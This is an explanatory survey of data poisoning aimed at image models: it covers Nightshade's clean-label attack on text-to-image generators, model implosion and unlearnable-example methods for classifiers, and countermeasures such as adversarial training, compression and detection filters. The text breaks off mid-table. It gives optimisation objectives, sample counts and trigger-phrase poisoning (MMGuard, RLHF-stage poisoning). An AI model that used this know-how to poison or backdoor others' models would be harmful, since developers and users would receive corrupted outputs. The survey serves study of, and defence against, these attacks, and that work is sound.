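Suppose the protector wants a generator to produce cats when prompted for a "dog". They start with ordinary captioned photographs, a surrogate generator, and the two concepts, which Shan and colleagues call C (the concept under attack, here "dog") and A (the destination, here "cat"). In their tests, Shan and colleagues picked A at random, but always replaced an object with an object and a style with a style.

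The program first uses a text encoder to score how close each caption is to the word "dog". It keeps the closest captions and draws the required number from them at random. "A photo of a dog" would score well, but a caption about a family holiday that happens to mention the dog would not, because much of its effect in training would go to other words. Each chosen caption keeps the real photograph that came with it.

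Next, the program uses the surrogate to generate one cat picture for each caption, always with the prompt "a photo of a cat". These are the anchor images. Like Glaze's restyled copies, they serve only as targets, and the protector never publishes them. Generated cat pictures have an advantage over scraped ones because a generator given such a short prompt tends to produce a plain, typical cat with little else in the frame.

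In the last step, the program pairs each dog photograph x_t with one anchor x_a and adjusts the pixels of the dog photograph to solve

minimise over δ: D(F(x_t + δ), F(x_a)) + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0), with p = 0.07

F and D are again the feature extractor and the distance between features. The second term is the same soft limit on visible change that Glaze uses, with a slightly larger budget (0.07 instead of 0.05). The optimiser ran for 500 steps per picture, which took an average of 94 seconds on a Titan RTX graphics card.

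Glaze's target is the same scene repainted in another style, so the optimiser has only the style to change. Nightshade's target, the anchor image, shows a different subject, such as a cat when the original shows a dog, so the optimiser changes whatever features distinguish the two. The result is a clean-label sample, which still looks like a dog and is captioned as one but has features close to those of a cat.

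A poisoned image is "close to a cat" in the feature extractor used in the optimisation, but not necessarily in other networks. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* examined how Nightshade images are represented inside a model built to detect and remove such perturbations. In that model, the images still grouped by their real content, and the perturbation appeared as a finer pattern within each group. The study describes this as a structured deformation of features rather than a change to another meaning. It did not examine a generator during training, so it doesn't contradict the account by Shan and colleagues, but it suggests that the resemblance to a cat is specific to certain networks.

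### What happens to the word "dog" during training

In each training step on one of these photographs, the denoiser receives a noisy, cat-like latent and the caption "a photo of a dog". Training reduces the denoiser's error by adjusting it to reconstruct something cat-like when cross-attention supplies the word "dog". Each step changes the model very little, but after enough of them, the word directs the denoiser towards a cat.

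Cross-attention maps, which show the parts of an image that the model connects with a given word, support this explanation. Shan and colleagues poisoned "hat" towards banana and "handbag" towards fork, and the maps for those words then highlighted a banana and a fork. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, found the same pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They fine-tuned the model on 20,000 image-text pairs, 200 of which steered "bird" towards chandeliers. The map for "bird" in the prompt "a photo of bird" then outlined a chandelier. When they poisoned "fish" instead, the map for "bird" still showed a bird.

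### Why consistent poison outweighs varied clean pictures

Poison samples can change what a model learns about dogs even when the training set contains far more clean dog pictures. Shan and colleagues attribute this to the consistency of the poison samples. Ordinary photographs of dogs vary in breed, pose, lighting and background, and their captions also mention beaches, owners, sofas and brands of dog food. Each one shifts the model's weights in a somewhat different direction, so the shifts partly cancel out. The poison samples all have captions that are plainly about dogs and features that point towards a typical cat, so their shifts add up. These shifts are also large, because a cat-like latent is a poor match for what the model has so far learned about "dog", and a large error causes a large correction.

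An idealised calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose every picture shifts the model's weights by a step of the same length. If the steps from N clean pictures pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would be only about √N steps long. Ten thousand clean pictures would then produce a combined shift of about 100 steps, which 100 poison samples could match if their steps all pointed the same way.

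Real dog photographs all show a dog, so they never cancel out that completely. The measurements reflect this. For the model trained from scratch, Shan and colleagues added increasing numbers of clean pictures related to the target and recorded how many poison samples they needed for a 90% success rate. The number of poison samples rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures, not to its square root, and averaged 2% of the clean pictures. In that setting, one poison sample therefore offset about 50 clean pictures. This is a large advantage, but the ratio is fixed, so if a trainer had ten times as many dog pictures, the protector would need ten times as much poison.

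### How the researchers tested it

The main tests covered two kinds of training. Shan and colleagues trained a latent diffusion model from scratch on one million pairs from Conceptual Captions, a public set of captioned web pictures. Each target concept had an average of 2,260 related clean pictures in this set. They also continued training three existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, each on 100,000 pairs from LAION-Aesthetic with the poison mixed in. (An appendix gives 50,000 instead.) They then prompted the models with the poisoned concepts and used both CLIP and human raters to count the images that failed to show them.

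| Poison samples per concept | Kind of poison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Nightshade | 70% to 80% success |
| 100 | Nightshade | 85% success (SDXL, by CLIP) |
| 200 | Nightshade | Above 84% success |
| About 800 | Glaze's perturbations used as poison | Needed for a successful attack |
| 500 to 1,000 | Mismatched captions | Needed for a successful attack |

With 100 or more poison samples, the poisoned SDXL's pictures mostly showed the destination concept. With fewer, some images still counted as correct but had obvious faults, such as a dog with six legs. The raters judged only 40% of these "correct" images usable after 25 samples, and 20% after 50. A model can therefore become noticeably worse at drawing a concept before it starts drawing another in its place.

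The main tests favoured the attack because the protector computed the perturbations on the clean version of the model under attack, so the feature extractors matched perfectly. In the transfer experiment with 200 samples, the attack succeeded up to 96% of the time when the models matched, compared with 72% to 90% when they differed.

The size of the update is a more serious limitation. If 0.1% of captions in LAION-Aesthetic mention "dog", a typical sample of 100,000 pairs contains about 100 of them. Adding 100 poison samples gives the model roughly one poisoned dog image for every clean one. Strikingly, the attack overrode what SDXL had learned from the vast number of dog images in its original training, but the update itself contained few clean dog images to counteract the poison. A larger update would contain more, and the experiment did not vary the quantities that determine how much this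 would matter for a commercial generator.

### Spread to related concepts

A user of a poisoned model might try to avoid the damage by asking for a "puppy" or a "husky" instead of a "dog", but in the tests this usually failed. Text encoders assign similar numbers to related words, so training that changes the response to "dog" also changes the response to words near it. Shan and colleagues call this bleed-through. They measured it on SDXL by grouping 2,000 concepts by their distance from the poisoned one, using the straight-line (L2) distance between the numbers that CLIP's text encoder assigns to each word.

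| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts at that distance (average) | Success, 100 samples | Success, 200 samples | Success, 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

According to Ding and colleagues, the laboratory treats two concepts as unrelated when their distance exceeds 4.8, a threshold that comes from measuring synonyms. By that standard, the poison also affects unrelated concepts, since with 300 samples more than half of the images were wrong for concepts at distances of 6 to 9. The 5% in the last row is no higher than an unpoisoned model's normal failure rate, so about 96% of the concepts were unaffected.

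Art styles behave in the same way. After Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art", SDXL also failed on "dragon" and on the name of Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy and science fiction painter, although neither prompt contains the poisoned words. This helps protectors, because imitators can't avoid the damage by using a synonym. But it also affects people the protector isn't trying to stop, such as anyone who just wants a picture of a dragon, and perhaps makes other artists' names less useful as prompts.

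Separate attacks can also combine. When the researchers poisoned "dog" and "fantasy art" in the same model, a prompt containing both triggered both.

### Persistence after more clean training

A company that notices a problem with its model might keep training it on clean data. Shan and colleagues tested this by training a poisoned SDXL on up to 200,000 further clean pairs. After all 200,000, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

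The arithmetic is the same as for the original update. If the clean pairs were typical of LAION-Aesthetic, only about 200 of the 200,000 would have mentioned "dog" and about 80 "fantasy". The result shows that general training does not remove the poison. It is much weaker evidence that the poison would survive if a developer knew which concept was broken and trained on that concept.

An experiment in *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this kind of targeted repair does work. Duan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 so that it drew Donald Trump when asked for a "joker". They then trained it further with clean reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training in which a separate model scores the generated images by how well people would like them. All the prompts in this stage were about jokers, and the poison's effect steadily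 weakened as the training went on. The attack was not Nightshade, and Duan and colleagues present the result mainly as background to their own method, which poisons the feedback stage itself. But the stage is now common, and the models that Shan and colleagues tested had not been through it. In Duan and colleagues' survey of 14 generators released since mid-2023, none had reported using it before May 2025, while all five with public technical reports from August 2025 onwards had done so.

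Ding and colleagues are less hopeful for the trainer when many concepts are poisoned at once. They find that existing defences neither prevent the damage nor repair it efficiently, and that the practical answer is to go back to a copy of the model saved before the attack. A developer who keeps such copies loses the training done since then and must find the bad data before trying again.

### Poisoning many concepts at once

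Artists draw many subjects, so independent users of Nightshade would target different words. Shan and colleagues therefore poisoned up to 500 concepts in one SDXL model and measured its general quality on ordinary prompts.

| Model | CLIP alignment (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL, no poison | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| SDXL, 100 concepts poisoned | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| SDXL, 250 concepts poisoned | 0.24 | 39.6 |
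| SDXL, 500 concepts poisoned | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Random noise | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 concepts poisoned, SDXL did worse on both measures than the 2017 generator used for comparison. With 500, its output was barely distinguishable from random noise. The decline also affected prompts that had not been targeted. It spread much further than the bleed-through from poisoning a single word, which leaves distant concepts almost untouched.

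Ding and colleagues studied this effect, which they call model implosion, in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They fine-tuned the model on 50,000 image-text pairs and poisoned between 100 and 500 common nouns with 40 samples each. "Seashell" and "balloon" were neither poisoned nor related to any poisoned word. Yet as the number of poisoned concepts grew, the pictures for both became incoherent and their cross-attention maps became scattered noise. The same collapse occurred in a model trained from scratch.

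The Nightshade paper describes 40 samples per concept as weak poisoning, which is true for any single concept. But poisoning 100 concepts at that rate takes 4,000 samples, or 8% of the training data, and poisoning 500 takes 20,000, or 40%. The single-concept results are surprising because very little poison is enough, whereas the tests with many concepts use a lot of it.

To explain the collapse, they treat learning as a matching problem between two large networks of points. The points in one are texts in numerical form, and in the other, images. Similar items lie close together within each network. The training pairs fix some of the matches, and the model has to infer the rest. It can do so because the two networks have roughly the same shape:

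D_img(x₁, x₂) ∝ D_txt(y₁, y₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are two images, y₁ and y₂ the texts that match them, and D the distance within each network. If two texts are close, their images should be close too. Matching "dog" to cats disturbs this relationship in one place, and the model can learn the exception. But if "bird" leads to chandeliers, "apple" to hats and "fish" to bicycles, with hundreds of similar exceptions, no simple matching fits all the pairs. A model with limited capacity then maps texts to compromise points in the image network that correspond to no recognisable picture. Unpoisoned words are also matched badly, because the model infers their matches from the same distorted relationships.

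Ding and colleagues define alignment difficulty, which measures how much a model would have to learn to fit a given set of pairs, and prove that it increases with the number of poisoned concepts. They conjecture that a real generator collapses when alignment difficulty becomes large, and support this with experiments on several datasets and model designs. They also find that clean-label poison, whose perturbed pictures are harder to notice, has to cover more concepts than plain mislabelling does to cause the same damage.

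*Awakening the Hydra* (2026), which comes from outside the laboratory, accepts that implosion occurs and offers a related explanation. It considers an attacker who wants to plant many hidden triggers in a generator without ruining it, and who therefore needs to avoid implosion. It attributes the instability to conflicts during training, in which one word is pulled towards several incompatible images, or the image regions that the model connects with different poisoned words overlap.

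### How the released application differs from the experiment

In all of these tests, one party controls both the image and the caption in each pair. Shan and colleagues chose captions close to the target word, matched them with photographs, altered the photographs and put the pairs directly into the training set. Ding and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker can modify both the images and their captions. An artist who uses the application, however, controls only the picture and perhaps some of the words around it on a web page.

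The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* describes how the developers tried to close this gap. When the user loads a picture, the application proposes a tag for it, which the user should correct if it is wrong. The tag must be a single term for the main subject. For a photograph of a girl in a forest, the guide recommends "girl", and for a drawing of Supergirl, the more specific "supergirl". The user also sets how strong the change is and how long the application searches for a good perturbation, but the steps in the guide do not include choosing a destination concept. Keegan's interview covered the possibility that a carmaker could use the method to make requests for luxury cars produce its own brand. The experimental version allows this because the attacker picks both concepts, but the application's settings, as the guide describes them, do not.

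The application uses the tag in place of carefully selected captions. The developers advise users to put it in the alt-text, the caption or other text near the picture. This is weaker than the captioning in the experiment, because an artist's own caption may give a title, a price and a client's name, and a trainer who recaptions the picture replaces all of it with a machine-written description. Even an accurate description will often be longer than the captions in the tests. If it reads "a girl in a red coat standing in a misty forest", the poison's influence is divided among several words, whereas the first step of the algorithm is meant to concentrate it on one.

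Artists also have to poison their images consistently without coordinating. The guide explains that the effect is strongest when every picture of a car is shifted towards the same wrong subject, such as a cow. In the experiment, a single program ensured this for all the samples of a concept. With thousands of users, it depends on people choosing the same tag and on the application assigning the same wrong subject to that tag each time. If one person enters "girl" and another "supergirl" for similar drawings, their pictures may be shifted towards different subjects. Bleed-through between related words might make up for some of this when the wrong subjects match, but could produce conflict when they differ. The published tests do not cover that situation.

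The researchers altered images drawn from LAION-Aesthetic and could make as many samples of a concept as they needed, whereas an illustrator with 200 works may have five that show a dog. One artist's portfolio is therefore unlikely to supply the 50 to 100 samples of a single concept that the tests required, unless the artist specialises in that subject. Shan also confirmed to Keegan that the application does not affect pictures that a company has already scraped, only those posted afterwards.

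Nightshade doesn't replace Glaze. When the developers released version 1.0 on 18 January 2024, they warned that it did not protect style and recommended that artists at risk of mimicry not post pictures treated with Nightshade alone. University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) tells users who want both to run Nightshade first and Glaze second, and warns that the marks may be more visible as a result. The developers were still testing how the two interact and planned a combined tool, but the latest version listed there, 1.0.2 of 2 April 2024, only fixed a fault on Apple computers. In the user guide, they say that the two tools "step on each other's toes a bit". *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* also found that applying the tools in sequence strengthened the detectable pattern.

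## Unlearnable examples: datasets that teach a model the wrong cue

Nightshade relies on a few poisoned pictures to outweigh many clean ones. A separate line of research assumes that protectors can alter every picture in a dataset, or at least every picture of one class, before anyone trains on it, which makes their task much easier. The altered pictures, which researchers call unlearnable examples, should look normal to people but be useless for training.

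Nearly all of this research concerns classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list, rather than image generators. Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, such as birds, ships and dogs. Researchers train a network on the altered pictures, then measure its accuracy on ordinary ones. ResNet-18, a small, widely used network, reaches about 95% accuracy after training on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, and random guessing gives 10%. In the results below, lower accuracy means stronger protection.

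### Error-minimising noise

AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth protect a picture by raising the model's error on it. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, did the opposite, with noise that brings the error close to zero. A network learns by correcting its errors, so a picture that causes almost no error teaches it almost nothing. The problem they solve is

minimise over θ: E [ minimise over δ: L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with no colour value changing by more than ε

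Here x is a picture, y its label, δ the noise and f_θ a surrogate classifier with adjustable weights θ. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, and E is the average over the dataset. The noise limit ε was 8/255 for the small pictures. The weights and the noise are both adjusted to reduce the same loss, so this is a "min-min" problem.

The program alternates between the two minimisations. It starts with an untrained surrogate and trains it for a few steps on the pictures with their current noise. It then holds the weights fixed and changes the pictures' pixels to lower the loss, trimming any change that exceeds the budget. It repeats this cycle until the surrogate labels nearly all the altered pictures correctly. Huang and colleagues found that the rounds of training must be short, presumably because a surrogate that already recognised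 birds by their beaks and wings would leave little error for the noise to remove.

The noise can be sample-wise, with a different pattern for each picture, or class-wise, with one pattern for all the pictures in a class. Class-wise noise is easier to follow in an example with only two classes.

Suppose a dataset contains only photographs of cats and dogs, and the protector adds a faint pattern to every cat and the opposite pattern to every dog. An untrained classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5. Ears, muzzles and fur help to tell the animals apart but are sometimes misleading, whereas the added pattern always matches the label. Once the classifier gives the pattern enough weight, the probability of the correct label might rise to 0.99, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.01. The correction in each training step is proportional to the remaining error, which has fallen from 0.5 to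 0.01. Each picture therefore changes the classifier fifty times less than it did at the start, and the classifier learns little more about ears and muzzles. An ordinary photograph of a cat contains neither pattern, so the classifier can only guess.

A pattern too faint for people to see can still be a strong cue, because a classifier can add it up over the whole picture. A 32-by-32 colour picture has 3,072 values. If the noise moves each value by 8/255 of the full range, it contributes about +96 to the total of a filter that matches the pattern for every cat, and about −96 for every dog. The photograph's own content is unrelated to the pattern, so its contributions mostly cancel out. If the values typically lie about a quarter of the range from their average, the content shifts the total by only about 14 in either direction.

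Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of noise on four datasets. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on ordinary pictures.

| Training data | Clean | Sample-wise noise | Class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 96% | 8% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 20% | 16% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 71% | 15% | 4% |
| ImageNet, first 100 classes | 60% or 77% | 12% | 3% |

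The lower clean figure for ImageNet comes from the sample-wise test, which used only a fifth of the pictures. The noise also worked on networks other than the surrogate, although VGG-11, an older design, still reached 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with sample-wise noise.

Huang and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, in which 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset protected all their photographs. The trained model recognised those 50 people in only 16% of their ordinary photographs, and everyone else in 86%. But it could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned what distinguishes faces in general from the other 10,525 people. They conclude that stopping a model from learning to extract features is much harder than making one class unlearnable. This is discouraging for artists, since an image generator also learns most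 of its features from other people's pictures.

### Error-maximising noise

Huang and colleagues had also tried noise that raises the error, and found that it did not stop a network from learning when each picture had its own pattern. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, reached the opposite conclusion with

maximise over δ: L(F(x + δ; θ*), y), with no colour value changing by more than ε

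F is a classifier that the protector has already trained on clean pictures. Its weights θ* stay fixed, so this method doesn't alternate between training the classifier and adjusting the noise. In a variant, the noise pushes all the pictures of a class towards the same wrong label, for example every dog towards "cat", while the published label stays "dog".

This noise cut ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.6% to 6.3%, which is worse than guessing. On the full ImageNet dataset, with 1,000 classes and over a million pictures, the basic version cut accuracy only from 66.6% to 36.6%, while the variant with fixed wrong labels cut it to 1.5%. Fowl and colleagues used 250 optimisation steps per picture and Huang and colleagues used 20, which may explain why their results disagree.

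Networks trained on pictures with error-maximising noise still learned useful features, but under the wrong names. In these tests, they labelled almost all the altered training pictures correctly. Suppose the noise gives a photograph of a dog features that another network associates with cats. A new network trained on that photograph with the label "dog" learns to call those features "dog", and then mistakes ordinary cats for dogs. Fowl and colleagues checked this by relabelling the altered pictures with the classes that the original classifier now assigned to them. Accuracy rose from 6.3% to 75.7%.

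Nightshade uses much the same principle but poisons only a small share of the training set, whereas the figures above come from datasets in which every picture carried the noise.

### The shortcut explanation and its critics

Although one method lowers the error and the other raises it, both leave a classifier unable to recognise ordinary pictures. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for what the different kinds of noise have in common. They trained a linear model, which can only weight pixel values and add them up, to predict each picture's class from the noise alone. It fitted the noise from every method they tested with 91.5% to 100% accuracy, but reached only 49.9% on the CIFAR-10 pictures themselves.

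They therefore describe the noise as a shortcut, an easy cue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Shortcuts also occur naturally. A network trained on photographs of cows in fields may rely on the grass and fail to recognise a cow without it.

Yu and colleagues tested whether an easy cue is enough by itself by generating random patterns that clustered by class, without using a model or the images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 13.5%, lower than the 19.9% they measured for error-minimising noise. The patterns took less than three seconds to make, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise. This is strong evidence that a simple cue is sufficient and that most of the slow optimisation is unnecessary when a network trains from scratch.

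In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023), Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues questioned whether the noise has to be linearly separable, meaning simple enough for a linear model to sort. Their counterexample was autoregressive noise, which a fixed rule generates from neighbouring values. A linear model could sort only 39.6% of this noise correctly, compared with 53.9% of clean pictures, yet ResNet-18 reached just 13.8% accuracy after training on the protected pictures. A two-layer network can still sort autoregressive noise, so the shortcut explanation still holds, but they suggest that "simple" may describe the noise better than "linearly separable".

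Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found that a network may learn useful features from protected pictures even though its answers are wrong. This matters more than their other finding to someone who wants to keep a model from learning anything from their work. To test for useful features, they kept those that ResNet-18 had learned and retrained only its final layer, which turns features into labels, on 5,000 clean pictures. The same method gave 36.0% accuracy with the features of an untrained network. The table shows the best result from any stage of training on protected data.

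| Noise in the training pictures | Accuracy with ordinary training | Best accuracy after retraining the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.5% | 34.1% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.6% | 39.6% |
| Autoregressive | 13.8% | 58.7% |
| Error-maximising | 8.0% | 70.0% |

Error-minimising noise kept the network from learning much. Error-maximising noise produced the lowest accuracy of the four methods but let the network learn the most, so an owner can't judge how well a method protects data by accuracy alone.

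### Mixing in clean pictures

The strongest results so far depend on protecting the whole dataset or every example of a class. Huang and colleagues also protected random shares of CIFAR-10 with sample-wise noise and compared training on all the images with training on only the clean ones.

| Share of pictures protected | Trained on the clean pictures only | Trained on clean and protected pictures |
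|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| 40% | 92.6% | 93.1% |
| 60% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| 80% | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| 100% | (none left) | 19.9% |

When a fifth of the pictures are left clean, the model's accuracy rises from 19.9% to 86.9%, so the method fails if the owner's aim is to damage the model. It comes close if the owner only wants their work to be useless to the trainer, because training on the clean fifth alone gives 84.3%, and adding the protected pictures raises that by only 2.6 percentage points.

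Fowl and colleagues got a similar result with error-maximising noise. On ImageNet, adding protected pictures to an equal number of clean ones reduced accuracy from 62.8% to 61.2%. A trainer would have done better to discard the protected pictures, but the loss is small enough to go unnoticed.

Protection works better when it covers a whole class. After Huang and colleagues added class-wise noise to every bird picture in CIFAR-10, a network trained on the data mislabelled almost all unaltered pictures of birds but still recognised the other nine classes. An illustrator can't protect every picture of a bird on the web, so the closest equivalent would be protecting every picture captioned with their name, including older work.

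### Adversarial training, projection and compression

A trainer without clean pictures can use adversarial training, which predates unlearnable examples. At each step, the training program finds the small change to a picture that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the changed picture with its correct label. The model gradually learns to ignore small changes.

Lue Tao and others argued in 2021 that adversarial training is a principled answer to unlearnable data, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recount. If the noise changes no pixel value by more than 8/255, the clean original lies within 8/255 of the protected picture, so a model that correctly labels everything within that distance must also label the original correctly.

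Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared adversarial training with their own method, orthogonal projection, which needs less computation. It trains a linear model on the protected pictures to find the combinations of pixel values that best predict the labels, then removes those combinations from every picture before the real training begins. The figures are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and higher figures are better for the trainer.

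| Noise in the training pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 87.2% | 90.2% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.6% | 85.6% | 65.2% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.5% | 85.6% | 90.0% |
| Error-maximising | 8.0% | 85.3% | 14.7% |
| Autoregressive | 13.8% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
| One altered pixel per class | 15.4% | 11.8% | 87.9% |

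Adversarial training defeats every kind of noise in the table except the last. That noise can change its one pixel by any amount, so the geometric argument does not apply to it. Projection removes class-wise patterns almost completely, because every picture in the class repeats them, but it does nothing against autoregressive noise. *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) therefore uses nonlinear transformations for such cases.

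Adversarial training, however, lowers accuracy on clean data, by seven points in the table. Fowl and colleagues cite a larger drop for a bigger network on ImageNet, from 76.1% to 47.9%. It also slows training, because every step needs extra optimisation. A company building a large model would be reluctant to accept these drawbacks for a few protected pictures. Stronger noise helps the protector somewhat. With three times the usual budget, Huang and colleagues reduced accuracy after adversarial training from about 85% to 79%, but a change that large may be visible.

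Compression takes far less computation. In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) tested simple compression against 12 methods for making data unlearnable. On average, it restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.7%, about 38 percentage points above the best earlier preprocessing method. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and much of the noise with it. Converting pictures to greyscale removes noise that differs between the colour channels.

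No single form of compression works against every kind of noise, so a trainer may need to try several. But websites and training pipelines often compress pictures anyway, which may weaken a perturbation before anyone tries to remove it.

### Starting from a pre-trained model

The early tests trained networks from scratch, which few people do in practice because fine-tuning an existing model takes less compute. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of noise, fine-tuning a ResNet-18 already trained to classify ImageNet pictures. On clean data, the fine-tuned model reached 84.1% accuracy.

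| Noise in the training pictures | Trained from scratch | Pre-trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising (Huang and colleagues) | 16.4% | 61.8% |
| Synthetic patterns (Yu and colleagues) | 13.5% | 54.2% |
| "Transferable" noise | 10.7% | 82.7% |
| "Robust" noise, designed to resist adversarial training | 15.2% | 74.5% |
| "Game" noise | 13.3% | 23.2% |

"Transferable" noise was the most effective in this table when the network was trained from scratch, but it had almost no effect on the pre-trained one. Error-minimising noise also had almost no effect on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 55.7% on clean data. "Game" noise held up best on CIFAR-10, but light JPEG compression then raised accuracy from 23.2% to 60.9%.

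The shortcut explanation accounts for this well. In a network with random weights, the noise is easier to learn than the content. A pre-trained network already responds to wings and wheels, so it can link them to the labels quickly, and the noise loses its advantage. When Li and colleagues replaced the pre-trained layers one after another with random ones, the protection gradually recovered.

To test whether the noise failed only because its makers had computed it on untrained surrogates, Li and colleagues recomputed the noise for three of the methods on pre-trained surrogates. Accuracy fell from 74.5% to 56.1% for "robust" noise, but hardly changed for error-minimising noise (59.8%) or "transferable" noise (82.7%).

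The effect of the noise also depends on which layers the trainer freezes, or leaves unchanged, during fine-tuning. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) froze different parts of a pre-trained ResNet-18. With autoregressive noise, accuracy was 12.4% when they froze the last two of the four blocks of layers, but 79.3% when they froze the first two. They argue that the early layers have learned the statistics of natural pictures and so filter out noise that looks nothing like those pictures.

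Style mimicry also starts from a pre-trained model. The experiments above used classifiers, so their figures don't apply directly to generators. But they suggest that a shortcut is less likely to displace what a generator has already learned than the original tests implied.

### Replies from 2026

Li and colleagues propose a method called BAIT, which trains its noise to override the content of a picture. As in the original method, the surrogate learns from pictures with their own class's noise. The program then puts the noise for "dog" on a picture of a cat and adjusts it until the surrogate answers "dog":

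minimise over δ: L(f_θ(x_i + δ_j), y_j), where i and j are different classes

The noise must therefore outweigh real cat features that the surrogate already recognises. On a pre-trained ResNet-18, BAIT held accuracy to 14.4% on CIFAR-10 and 20.8% on CIFAR-100. With JPEG compression, CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed below 28% until the harshest setting, where it rose to 68.1%. These are the best results against pre-trained models in the BAIT paper's comparison. However, BAIT gives all pictures in a class the same noise, the kind that orthogonal projection removes most easily. The paper's main tests of countermeasures also cover only JPEG and three common ways of varying training pictures. Zhang and colleagues rank tests against such routine operations below tests against countermeasures aimed at the protection itself.

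Wang and colleagues instead use a pre-trained reference model to guide the optimisation of the noise, so that the early layers respond to the altered picture as they would to a natural one and the misleading cue emerges only in the deeper layers. They chose this design because noise computed for one set of pre-trained weights transferred poorly to others. They report better protection than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, even when the trainer freezes the early layers.

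*DiffUE* (Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) alters a picture's overall appearance instead of adding noise to its pixels. It uses a diffusion autoencoder, which represents the picture as a list of 512 numbers for overall appearance and a separate code for fine detail. DiffUE adjusts the 512 numbers to minimise the surrogate's error, then generates a new version of the picture. This slightly shifts the lighting or tone instead of adding grain, and the user can steer it towards a chosen change, such as adding a smile. Because there is no fixed pixel pattern to filter out, Meerza and colleagues expect the protection to survive compression, greyscale conversion and adversarial training. On four datasets, they report a better balance between picture quality and protection than older methods.

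DiffUE may suit someone posting a holiday photograph, who might welcome a filter effect. But it regenerates the whole picture, and lighting and tone are part of a painter's work, so a painter may not accept the result even if the numerical change is small.

Unlearnable examples have spread beyond pictures to text, music and video. The extension most relevant to publishers protects pairs of pictures and text, which companies use to fine-tune vision-language models, which can answer questions about images. In *To See is Not to Learn*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why ordinary unlearnable pictures are not enough to protect these pairs. The text beside a protected picture still carries usable information, and the model learned enough in pre-training to work out what the picture shows.

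Their method, MMGuard, adds faint noise to the picture and a short trigger phrase to the text, both optimised to make the published answer easy for the model to predict. It also steers the model's attention towards the noise and trigger and away from the real content. A model fine-tuned on such pairs should come to depend on cues that ordinary questions lack. Zhao and colleagues compute the protection on several models at once and test it on nine open models and six datasets, including cases where the protector knows nothing about the trainer's model. They report that performance consistently falls, even when trainers purify the data, use adversarial training or mix in other data.

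MMGuard depends on the trainer keeping the published text. Recaptioning the pictures, as makers of image generators now do, would remove the trigger phrase and leave only the noise in the pictures.

### What a certified bound guarantees

Each accuracy figure above describes particular training runs, and a more skilled trainer might achieve higher accuracy. Some researchers have therefore looked for a mathematical limit on accuracy that holds for many possible models. For example, Provably Unlearnable Examples, by Wang and colleagues, uses a technique called parametric smoothing to calculate an upper bound on test accuracy.

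The protector trains a reference model on the protected data, makes many copies with small random changes to the weights, and measures how well the copies classify ordinary pictures. If even the better copies do badly, a statistical argument puts an upper limit on the accuracy of models with similar weights. This is more informative than a single test because it covers models that nobody has trained. It can also reveal fragile protection, where the reference model fails but slight changes to its weights would make it accurate.

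The guarantee applies only within a certain distance of the reference model's weights. A trainer who starts from different pre-trained weights may end up far outside that range, and one who uses a different type of network has no comparable weights. Even retraining the final layer on clean pictures, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did, could take the model outside that range. The bound may also be correct but well above the level of random guessing, which would give the owner little protection.

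## Detecting protected images before training

Adversarial training, compression and the other countermeasures to unlearnable data treat every picture in a dataset the same way, which makes sense when most pictures are perturbed. A company that scrapes the web expects a few protected pictures among millions of ordinary ones, so it would rather find those few and leave the rest unchanged.

### The filters that Nightshade's developers tried

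Shan and colleagues tested several such filters on Nightshade, using 300 poison samples for each targeted concept. They assumed that the trainer knows how Nightshade works and has the surrogate model the protector used to compute the perturbations.

In the table, recall is the share of poisoned pictures that a filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged pictures that are poisoned. The false-positive rate, the share of clean pictures that the filter flags, was 10% in every row.

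| What the filter looks for | Kind of poison | Precision | Recall | Effect of removing flagged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
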